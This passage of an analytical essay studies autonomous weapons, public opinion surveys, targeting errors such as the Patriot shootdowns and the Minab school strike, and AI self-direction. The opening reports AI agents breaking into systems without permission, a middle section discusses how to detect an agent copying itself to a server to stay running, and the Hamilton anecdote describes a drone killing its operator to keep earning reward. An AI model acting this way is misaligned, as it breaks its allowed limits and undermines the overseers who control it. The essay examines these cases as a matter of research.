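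OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into systems without permission while pursuing a task. These break-ins are the best evidence that the danger is real, because escaping a test environment is much more like evading a price cap than being caught in a price spiral. Those who think the fear rests on a misunderstanding can correctly say that the agents did not choose their own goals and that people set up the tests, but this would not reassure the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

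These six cases are famous, so they cannot show how common each kind of incident is. The older ones are also weak evidence about the future, because nobody in 1980 or 2010 had given agents general-purpose tools and connected them to the internet. Decades of false alarms about self-directing machines therefore don't prove that the next alarm will be false.

### What would show self-direction

Suppose an agent that orders stock for a supermarket also rents a server and stores a copy of itself there. An investigator would need to rule out several mundane explanations before concluding that the agent had aims of its own, although many people would take its behavior as proof.

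When an agent seems to act on its own, someone may have told it to. The instruction could be in the owner's prompt or hidden in a web page that the agent read. A person could also have used the agent's account, as people could on Moltbook. Complete records of the agent's inputs and outputs would usually show whether it acted on its own.

The copy might also help with the job, for example by keeping the orders going if the first server failed. Researchers could check this by giving the same model unrelated work, such as translating menus or sorting photographs. If it still rented servers, even when the cost ruined the work, the assigned task would no longer explain its behaviour.

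Imitation is harder to rule out, because models have learned from many stories in which machines copy themselves to survive. A model that is only imitating these stories should stop when the setting no longer suggests them. If an agent does aim to copy itself, it should keep trying after researchers change its name, language and instructions, and it should look for another way to store a copy if they close its server account.

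Training also affects whether a model that aims to stay in operation counts as directing itself. It would be doing so in the full sense if the aim arose from training that its makers meant for something else, because nobody would have assigned it. If they had deliberately rewarded the model for staying in operation, they would have assigned the aim.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the model, using the technique that Anthropic's researchers used to strengthen the Golden Gate Bridge concept. Researchers could look inside the supermarket's model for a representation of staying in operation. If weakening it stopped the copying without changing the orders, they would have good reason to think they had found an aim. Current tools are not reliable enough to make such a result conclusive, and a model that can recognise a test might not show the aim in a laboratory at all. Outside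 researchers would therefore also need records of how agents behave in ordinary use, but most of these records belong to the companies that sell or use the agents.

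## What people think of autonomous weapons, and what changes their minds

Most people with an opinion on autonomous weapons have never seen one, and armies keep much of what they know about them secret. The opinions must come from elsewhere, and the three views disagree about where. If opposition rests on a misunderstanding, it should depend on film images and words that evoke them, and facts about a particular weapon should hardly change it. If opposition responds to a real danger, it should grow or shrink with what people learn about the weapon's mistakes. If talk of autonomous machines shields the people in charge from blame, we would expect the public to worry about the machine and overlook who would be responsible for its victims.

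### What Americans said in 2013

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran one of the first surveys on autonomous weapons, in which YouGov questioned 1,000 Americans in May 2013. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports the results. For the main question, YouGov told respondents that people pilot drones by remote control, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". It then asked how they felt about the trend toward using "completely autonomous" weapons in war. Of those who answered, 39% were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed, while 10% were strongly in favour and 16% somewhat in favour. Another 18% were not sure.

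In response to a second question, 53% supported a campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a life, 19% opposed it, and 28% were unsure.

The main question describes task autonomy accurately, without implying that the machine has its own aims. But it leaves out what the weapon would attack and whether it would make more mistakes than a soldier. The answers therefore show people's first reaction to the idea, which may differ from their opinion of a particular weapon.

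Carpenter wrote in a 2013 Duck of Minerva blog post, *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, that opposition was concentrated among the highly educated, the well-informed and the military, and was highest among active-duty troops. This counts against the idea that ignorance explains the opposition, although people who follow the news don't necessarily understand AI. The finding about troops is weak, because a nationally representative sample of 1,000 would include only a handful of them.

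Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words, then sorted the explanations by theme. She reported on Good Authority, a website where political scientists discuss their research, that three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Some opponents worried about hackers, malfunctions or a future American tyrant. Only "a very small number" mentioned a robot uprising. Most supporters wanted to protect American troops, and hardly anyone on either side thought the weapons might spare foreign civilians.

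Many of these objections are close to the opposite of the fear in the films. The network in *The Terminator* is frightening because it has a mind and has decided what to do. Carpenter's respondents complained that a robot can't think or decide for itself, and one wrote that robots "can't understand what they're doing". That person does not seem to be confusing a machine's autonomy with a human being's, which is the mistake Johnson and Verdicchio describe.

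Still, people do not always know where a feeling comes from, and may not admit it if they do. Someone who is picturing the Terminator may write about conscience because it sounds more sensible. One respondent who was unsure mentioned both "too much room for error" and "the terminator in real life". Others gave no reason beyond disgust, such as "It's creepy and inhumane". Carpenter called her sorting of the answers preliminary in a post on Duck of Minerva, and the line between a moral objection and a gut reaction depends on who sorts them.

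Later polls found similar opposition in other countries. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 survey of 18,795 people, in which 22% supported the weapons. Opposition was 60% in China, 52% in the United States and 41% in Israel, where support was also 41%. In India, 50% supported the weapons and 37% opposed them. Ipsos, like Carpenter, contrasted the weapons with drones that people control and gave no further context.

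In December 2020, Ipsos polled people in 28 countries and found that 62% opposed autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). Human Rights Watch helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban and paid for the poll. Carpenter's independent survey had found similar opposition in the United States, so the sponsorship probably doesn't explain the result. But all three polls measured people's reactions to a weapon they knew almost nothing about.

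### Whether the name or the films matter

Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots", and critics have accused them of frightening the public with the phrase. Carpenter tested this in her 2013 survey. Half the sample read about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". In the second question, half read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and half about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording had almost no effect, and concluded that campaigners were expressing concern the public already had rather than creating it.

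About 500 people read each version, so a difference of up to six percentage points could be due to chance, and the survey could have missed a small effect. Both versions of the main question also described a machine that decides for itself when to fire, and the word "lethal" adds little to that description. The name could matter more to someone who sees only "killer robots" in a headline.

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then tested directly whether films affect opinion. In an experiment they published in 2018 and summarised on Good Authority, they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the question about autonomous weapons and half after. If a reminder of the films makes people more hostile to the weapons, the first half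 should have been more opposed.

Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the survey mentioned the films first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans.

The effect of question order is better evidence than people's viewing habits, because the researchers controlled the order. It suggests that thinking about the films increases opposition to autonomous weapons among a small group of fans.

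The lack of an effect on everyone else is harder to interpret. An American who has never watched *The Terminator* probably still knows roughly what happens in it. If such films have shaped everybody's idea of an armed robot, an experiment that reminds half the sample of them would find no effect, because the films already influence the other half. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have catalogued stories about intelligent machines much more thoroughly than they have studied how those stories affect the public.

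The two experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that films cause opposition to autonomous weapons, in which a frightening word or a familiar robot turns people against a weapon they would otherwise accept. They cannot rule out that films influence people more slowly, over a lifetime.

### Two political scientists on what makes a question fair

Michael Horowitz asked a version of Carpenter's question but gave some people more information. Some read that autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Some read that the weapons would protect American troops. Among those given no extra information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% favoured them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more useful, and Horowitz concluded in 2016 that opposition depends on context.

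Because of this, Horowitz thought it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens Clause, which opponents of the weapons cite. The clause is a passage in the laws of war that invokes "the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty gives a specific rule.

Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had asked leading questions. Pollsters can also raise support for torture by telling people to assume it works. Horowitz had tested only points in the weapons' favour, and no scenario in which they killed civilians or malfunctioned, although people in Carpenter's own survey had raised such worries. She thought he had measured how far people would go against their conscience for practical reasons, which reveals little about the conscience itself.

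She added that 50% of his respondents remained strongly opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure is puzzling, since only 48% had been opposed at all when they read no such claim.

Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and he strongly suspected that bad news about the weapons would increase the opposition. He also denied that Carpenter's question was neutral. People who hate all weapons will oppose autonomous ones, and their answers will be counted as views about autonomy. Since few people have thought about the subject, a question asked without context may also record opinions they formed only when asked.

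Carpenter and Horowitz were arguing about two different questions. Carpenter's method is better for finding out what comes to mind when people are not prompted, but it gives them no evidence, so it cannot show whether evidence would change their minds. Horowitz's method can show this, and his result counts against the idea that people oppose these weapons whatever they are told.

Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios still applies. Someone who responds to good news about a weapon but not to bad news isn't weighing the evidence fairly. Horowitz also left open whether people objected to the autonomy or to the weapon. A study can fix both problems by asking people to choose between an autonomous weapon and one that a person controls, and by varying which makes more mistakes.

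### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) came close to such a test in *Algorithmic Aversion*. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations task force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander learns of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between two drones. A human pilot controls one and decides what its missile hits. A computer program controls the other and, once someone activates it, picks the target without further human input. Either drone would keep the troops safe, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

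The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the story. One gave no figures for the risk of hitting civilians. In another, data from previous operations showed the same risk for both drones. A third added that officers would be held to account for any unlawful killing. In the last two, the risk was modestly or much higher for the human-piloted drone. Everyone then said which drone the commander should use.

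Only 7% of those who read no figures chose the autonomous drone. Support was roughly 13% among those who read that the risks were equal, and about 61% among those who read that the autonomous drone was modestly safer. The last two percentages were calculated from odds ratios in the article. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 7% corresponds to odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Reading that the risks were equal doubled these odds, and reading that the autonomous drone was modestly safer multiplied them by another 10.24, to about 1.55.

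A large safety advantage raised support only slightly more than a modest one. The odds of support were 1.24 times as high as with a modest advantage, which put support at about 66%, but the difference could be due to chance.

When the risks were equal, nearly nine in ten participants chose the drone with a human pilot. If participants had cared only about mistakes, we would expect them to split roughly in half, so those who chose the human pilot either did not believe the figures or cared about something besides mistakes. Yet about half of all participants would apparently give up that preference for a modest gain in safety, so for them a human pilot decides the choice only when the risks are similar.

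About a third still wanted a human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer. These people may still be responsive to evidence. A person who believes that no machine should ever choose whom to kill has no reason to change her mind when she learns that the drone kills fewer of the wrong people, because her objection isn't about how well it performs. She would be insensitive to evidence if she kept insisting that the drone made more mistakes.

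People's beliefs about mistakes before they were given any figures also mattered. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 300 Americans to estimate the risk that each drone would misidentify its target. The average was around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the other. People who thought the autonomous drone was relatively safer were more likely to choose it. It would be rash to attribute the 55% estimate to films, since there is no agreed true figure to compare it with, but nothing in the story participants read suggested that the program was worse.

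Their explanations were mostly practical. One thought that a person could better tell innocent civilians from "the 'bad guys'", and another that AI was not yet advanced enough. Someone else had a worry like Wiener's, and expected fewer "unexpected actions" from a drone with a pilot. Some people objected on principle, saying that a computer has no compassion or that killing needs "human hands".

Participants in the experiment had to pick a drone and could not call off the strike, so the 61% includes people who would rather have neither. Forcing this choice solves Horowitz's problem of separating autonomy from weapons, but it also means that the figure does not measure support for autonomous weapons. No version of the experiment made the autonomous drone the more dangerous of the two, so Carpenter's complaint about one-sided information still applies.

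The participants also learned the risks from a story that gave them no reason to doubt the figures. In practice, such figures would come from an army or a manufacturer. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that people with little trust in AI might well ignore a general who said his drones had an excellent record.

### Responsibility and dignity

Two of the most common arguments against autonomous weapons do not depend on how often the weapons make mistakes. One is that nobody could be held responsible for what a weapon did. According to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, about 53% of opponents in the 2020 Ipsos poll agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. The other is that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. About 66% of opponents in the same poll said that this would cross a moral line.

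In a survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if a drone was autonomous, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. But people who held these views were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone. In another survey, support for autonomous weapons was about the same whether or not the story people read mentioned officers who would answer for an unlawful killing.

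That result partly supports the critics who say that talk of autonomous machines shields the people behind them. Most people can see, when asked, that an autonomous weapon makes it harder to assign blame, but they rarely brought this up on their own and it did not affect their decision. However, the mention of accountable officers may have failed to convince anyone. A participant who remembered how few people were convicted over My Lai would have had good reason to be sceptical.

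A month later, the researchers surveyed the same participants again to measure their concern about dignity, and 836 replied. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity and whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and presented a scenario in which a machine carried out executions in prisons. People who showed more concern were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but their concern made less difference when the other drone was more dangerous to civilians.

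The word "dignity" may not capture what bothers people. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a program and being killed by a person, but 41% thought it less ethical for a program to kill. Philosophers who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have identified a real unease, though most of the public would describe it differently.

### Whether the result holds elsewhere

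The drone experiment included only Americans and described a terrorist enemy, against whom people might approve of almost anything. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore joined Anja Dahlmann for a larger study in 2026, *Mind over Metal*, which covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They again varied the information about targeting risks, and also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

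*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work, reports that people in all four countries responded to the risks in similar ways, though support was higher in China than elsewhere. Whether the enemy was a state or a terrorist group had no significant effect.

So the sensitivity to mistakes is not limited to Americans, or to people who grew up on one country's films. But the higher support in China contrasts with Ipsos's 2018 finding that 60% of Chinese respondents opposed the weapons. Opinion may have changed since then, or the Chinese public may dislike the weapons in general but accept them in a specific scenario, as many Americans do.

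A person's reasons for a view on autonomous weapons should determine which facts could change her mind. *Morally opposed* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) sorts people by whether their view is a moral conviction and by whether they care about what the weapon is or what it does. An earlier version (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) named four types: moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology sceptic.

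Soldiers can oppose the same autonomous weapon for different reasons, and those reasons affect whether evidence should change their minds. Suppose one soldier thinks it is wrong for any machine to choose whom to kill, and a second thinks the weapon is wrong because more children will die. A third has no moral objection but expects it to miss, and a fourth just doesn't trust gadgets. A good trial result should win over the third soldier, and also the second if the trial covers civilian deaths. The first can accept the result and remain opposed, because his objection doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs. If the fourth dismisses the result, he is ignoring evidence.

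Horowitz and Maxey used two waves of a large American election survey and found that moral conviction was common, that people opposed the weapons for a mixture of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This largely settles Horowitz's old argument with Carpenter. Carpenter was right that much of the opposition is moral, and Horowitz that some of it would change in response to facts, because moral concern for civilians depends partly on facts about how the weapons affect them.

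People also object to whole categories of weapon that have nothing to do with robots. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) describes an experiment in which Americans judged imaginary strikes that varied at random in weapon type, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. The number of deaths mattered most, but people still had strong preferences among types of weapon when everything else was equal. They preferred cyber attacks to conventional strikes, conventional strikes to cluster munitions, and cluster munitions to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Films about weapons that develop a will of their own don't explain the aversion to poison gas. The third of participants who rejected the safer drone may likewise have been objecting to the type of weapon itself.

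### Six military uses in nine countries

Autonomous weapons are only a small part of what armies do with AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people about six military uses of AI, which varied in whether they were lethal and how much control humans had. Ipsos ran the survey online in early 2026, with 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated each use from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The table gives the average ratings in five of the countries.

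| What the military uses AI for | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 | 5.41 |
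| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 | 4.98 |

The last use, fully autonomous lethal force, had the lowest rating in all nine countries. But its average was below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89), so most of the averages lean towards acceptance. The article at one point gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British average above it too and make acceptance look stronger than it was.

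The averages probably also overstate support for military AI, because they leave out many likely sceptics. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. Those who gave no rating tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to lethal autonomy.

The wording also favours the autonomous weapon. Respondents read about a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", which implies that it protects someone and hits the right target. The drone experiments suggest that the second assumption matters a great deal. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably have met more opposition.

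The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control, with averages of 6.05 in the United States and 6.17 in Germany, again on a scale from 1 to 7. Anyone who meant this literally should have rated the autonomous defence system close to 1, yet its average ratings were above 4. Some people may hold the principle only until they consider a specific case, and others may not have thought of destroying enemy units as a decision about life and death. This is a reason for caution about any poll that asks only about the principle.

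### Why worry about AI went with support

Jungherr and colleagues tested what kind of person approves of military AI. They had expected people who saw more risk in AI to approve less. They measured perceived risk with four items: job losses, voter manipulation, losing control over our lives as AI makes more decisions, and threats to humanity's existence. The last two are close to the fear of machines beyond control.

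The result was the opposite. Among people who gave similar answers on the other measures, support for the six uses taken together was 0.10 of a point higher for each extra point of perceived risk. The effect is small, since someone who scored 6 on risk would rate military AI only 0.4 of a point higher than someone who scored 2. It also held for the autonomous defence system, where support was 0.15 of a point higher for each point of risk.

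Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think of AI as an arms race. Someone in Finland may believe that AI is dangerous but also that Russia will use it, and conclude that Finland needs it too. In Finland and three other European countries, people who distrusted Russia more were somewhat more supportive of autonomous weapons. Jungherr and colleagues also cite *AI on the Battlefield* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) among research that links rivalry between states to support for such weapons.

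Their other explanation is that people who rate AI as risky may consider it important, and so might rate both its dangers and its benefits highly. Familiarity could have a similar effect, because people who know more about AI may see more of both.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with survey statements and choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make unrelated answers rise together. This would also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had predicted less support. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to everything, but that check would have missed people with only a mild tendency to agree.

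The researchers compared people with equally strong moral objections to lethal autonomy. If fear of AI lowers some people's support by leading them to form such an objection, this comparison hides that part of its effect. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show which attitude came first. The result therefore doesn't mean that frightening people about AI would make them support autonomous weapons, but it does make it hard to argue that general dread of AI is what turns the public against military uses of it.

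Moral objection to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. It was linked mainly to support for the autonomous defence system, where each additional point of objection went with 0.13 of a point less support. People who object to machines that kill on their own do not seem to extend that objection to uses involving satellite images.

How much good people expected from AI was by far the best predictor of their support. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for the six uses and 0.53 points more for the autonomous defence system. A hawkish attitude to foreign policy was the second-best predictor for the six uses, at 0.17. The questions about benefits covered economic growth, government planning, communication between parties and voters, and threats to humanity, but not weapons.

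This is a clearer example of judging weapons by the wrong thing than any of the answers from people who are afraid. AI's effect on the Italian economy doesn't show whether an Italian drone can tell a farmer from a soldier. Jungherr and colleagues joke that experience with smart toasters may matter more than fear of killer robots. If they are right, good or bad experiences with chatbots could change what voters think of a weapon even when the weapon stays the same. Again, the evidence is only a correlation, and general optimism about technology might explain both answers.

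Sentiment can also make people too trusting of autonomous weapons, a possibility that the debate about killer robots usually ignores. A person who loves her chatbot may trust an armed drone too much, for much the same reason that a fan of *The Terminator* may be too suspicious of it.

### The comfort of a human in the loop

People in all nine countries rated AI that identifies targets for air strikes above the midpoint of the scale, by 0.67 of a point in the United Kingdom and by at least 0.8 in the other eight. AI that suggests attacks during a battle was rated nearly as highly in most countries. Both are forms of decision support, and ratings dropped much further when no person approved the attack.

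The difference makes sense if the officer checks the machine's suggestions. But the question about attack options leaves out how long the officer has to decide, how many suggestions arrive in an hour and whether the officer can see the reasons for them. Officers under pressure may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The weapon that people find acceptable could then make the same mistakes as the one they reject, even though an officer approved each attack.

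None of these surveys asked people to compare an autonomous weapon with an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target. The participants who chose the piloted drone imagined someone who would look carefully at the village. One explained that at least a human would be "making the ultimate decision".

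## The dangers of autonomous weapons compared with the dangers people imagine

The Patriot missile batteries that the US Army used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq also had people to make the final decision. A Patriot's radar tracks whatever flies nearby, and its software classifies each object and either recommends a shot or, in automatic mode, fires. During the invasion, Patriots killed three airmen from their own side. No documented case comes closer to the films in which a weapon turns on its makers, but these deaths happened because the software mistook aircraft for missiles and the crews trusted its classifications.

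### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily ask anyone else what the object was. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The inquiry noted that the crew's training had taught them to recognise threats in general but not to identify false alarms.

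Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre explains that the software had reported a missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to ready the launchers but did not order them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

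The officers who dealt with NORAD's false alarms in 1980 could check their screens against satellites, radars and other command posts. The crew in Kuwait had much less information to check against, so "automation bias" describes only part of what went wrong. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operators had been "trained to trust the system's software". That made sense for a heavy missile attack, when there would be no time to think, but Iraq never launched one. According to the same report, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

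Programmers had written the Patriot's rules, so the British investigators could at least look up its criteria, which they could not have done with a trained network.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that had learned to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. It earned points for each missile it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. When its trainers took points away for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send it orders.

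The Royal Aeronautical Society, which ran the conference, described this in its summary as a simulated test, and newspapers around the world repeated the story. The Air Force denied that any such test had happened. Hamilton then said he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the Society, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

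Hamilton may be right about that. The drone in his story has only the aims its trainers assigned, and it resembles Wiener's war-game machine and the OpenAI agents that broke into computers. But the drone's software would have to represent the operator, the operator's location and how the orders arrived. A Patriot's software cannot represent any of this. A general-purpose model might, so the story is more plausible as a warning about putting such models in charge of weapons than as a description of the weapons of 2023.

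### Why a 99% accurate classifier can be wrong half the time

The Patriots' mistakes are examples of a more common danger, which a small calculation can explain. Suppose a drone scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and the rest are non-targets such as tractors and buses. Its classifier is right 99% of the time for both groups, so it correctly identifies 99 of the military vehicles and mistakes 99 of the 9,900 other objects for targets. Half of the 198 objects it selects for attack are therefore non-targets.

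As in the example of the police chief and the passport photographs, the classifier works as advertised, but its targets are rare. Its results are very different in places where targets are more common or even rarer.

| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
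| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A manufacturer who tests the classifier on equal numbers of tanks and tractors can truthfully report that 99% of its alarms are correct. If an army then uses it over a town with ten armoured vehicles, about ten alarms in eleven will be false. The 99% figure could mislead even someone who understands what the machine is, such as an officer with a degree in computer science, if nobody told her how the test was done.

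An officer who checks each alarm can help a great deal. If she rejects nine in ten of the 99 false alarms, about ten remain. If she is tired or has learned to trust the system, and rejects only one in five, about 79 remain. The errors might also be hard for her to catch because they are alike. For example, the false alarms could all be one local model of lorry with a pipe on its roof, which looks like a rocket launcher to her as well.

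The Defense Science Board made a similar point about the Patriots. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units, so the units had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. With two million chances and an error rate of one in a million, we would expect two mistaken shootings.

### Unfamiliar conditions and the Kargu-2 in Libya

The calculation assumes that the classifier stays 99% accurate wherever it is used, which is optimistic. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes a system that engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training to detect people by filming Marines walking. On the seventh day, they asked eight Marines to approach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. It detected none of the eight. The system had learned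 to recognise Marines who were walking, and its trainers discovered how limited that was only because the Marines tried such unusual approaches.

Weapons in use are harder to learn from, because outsiders often cannot tell what the software did. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had pursued retreating forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar in Libya a year earlier. The panel said the drones included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that its programming let it attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

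The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 was choosing its own targets when it attacked, or that one had killed anybody, but many news reports announced that a robot had hunted people down on its own for the first time. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button, although the company's advertising had promoted its machine-learning software. The case remains unresolved because the wreckage can look the same whether an operator or a program chose the target.

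It is unclear how often armies use autonomous weapons. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but there has been no widespread rollout. Software that helps people choose targets is much more common. Both sides in Ukraine use AI to help choose targets, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

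### The school at Minab

No one has shown that an autonomous weapon was involved in the deadliest mistake in which investigators have examined AI's role. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says reports range from 150 to 175 deaths, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths.

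American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) classifies it as decision support and reports that it identified high-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven also uses material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

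With its help, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds, though each target may have received more attention than that, because many teams worked at once and may have prepared some targets long before. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

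Accounts of the school strike agree that the information the Americans had was years out of date. The Americans had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people who planned the strike because the databases were not connected. Semafor adds that public information showed a school there, and that satellite pictures revealed new walls and a separate entrance. Someone with only the old file would have had little reason to look for these changes.

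Accounts differ on what AI contributed. Semafor's sources blamed people. Bloomberg, citing officials who took part in an unpublished Pentagon review, listed too much reliance on AI among the contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staff cuts. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that this attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered tools in Maven. Defense One (2026) warned against imagining that a chatbot ran the targeting, because Claude is only one part of the system.

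These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If people left a school listed in the database as a naval facility, a program that ranked the entries could recommend it without making any error of its own. Officers who trusted the recommendation would then be relying on an old file they hadn't read. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI, but most of the failures in his article are failures to update, connect or staff something, and relying too heavily on a program is also a human failure.

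The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If so, the strike had the human approval that people in the opinion surveys found reassuring. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

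Responsibility is also unclear, but so far this is more because of secrecy than because a trained network is opaque. The Pentagon could publish the analyst's note, the state of the databases and the name of the approving officer. Two conclusions about the strike also don't depend on explaining what happened inside Maven. The Asser Institute's analysis argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target would struggle to deny that they at least accepted the risk to civilians. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

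*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into the early use of AI targeting software in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when the Americans introduced it there. Supporters of the software often argue that it will make strikes more precise, but the investigation found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, because commanders may also have ordered more strikes or riskier ones.

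### Escalation and automated nuclear threats

Rapid escalation has the least evidence from actual wars. The market crash of 2010 showed how quickly programs can respond to one another, and two armed systems might respond to each other just as quickly, before their commanders noticed. In a small example from the 2003 war, a Patriot's radar locked on to an American F-16 about two days after the Tornado's crew died. The pilot took the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange ended there. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND Corporation war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. But this was a single game, and the results of a war game depend on its players and rules.

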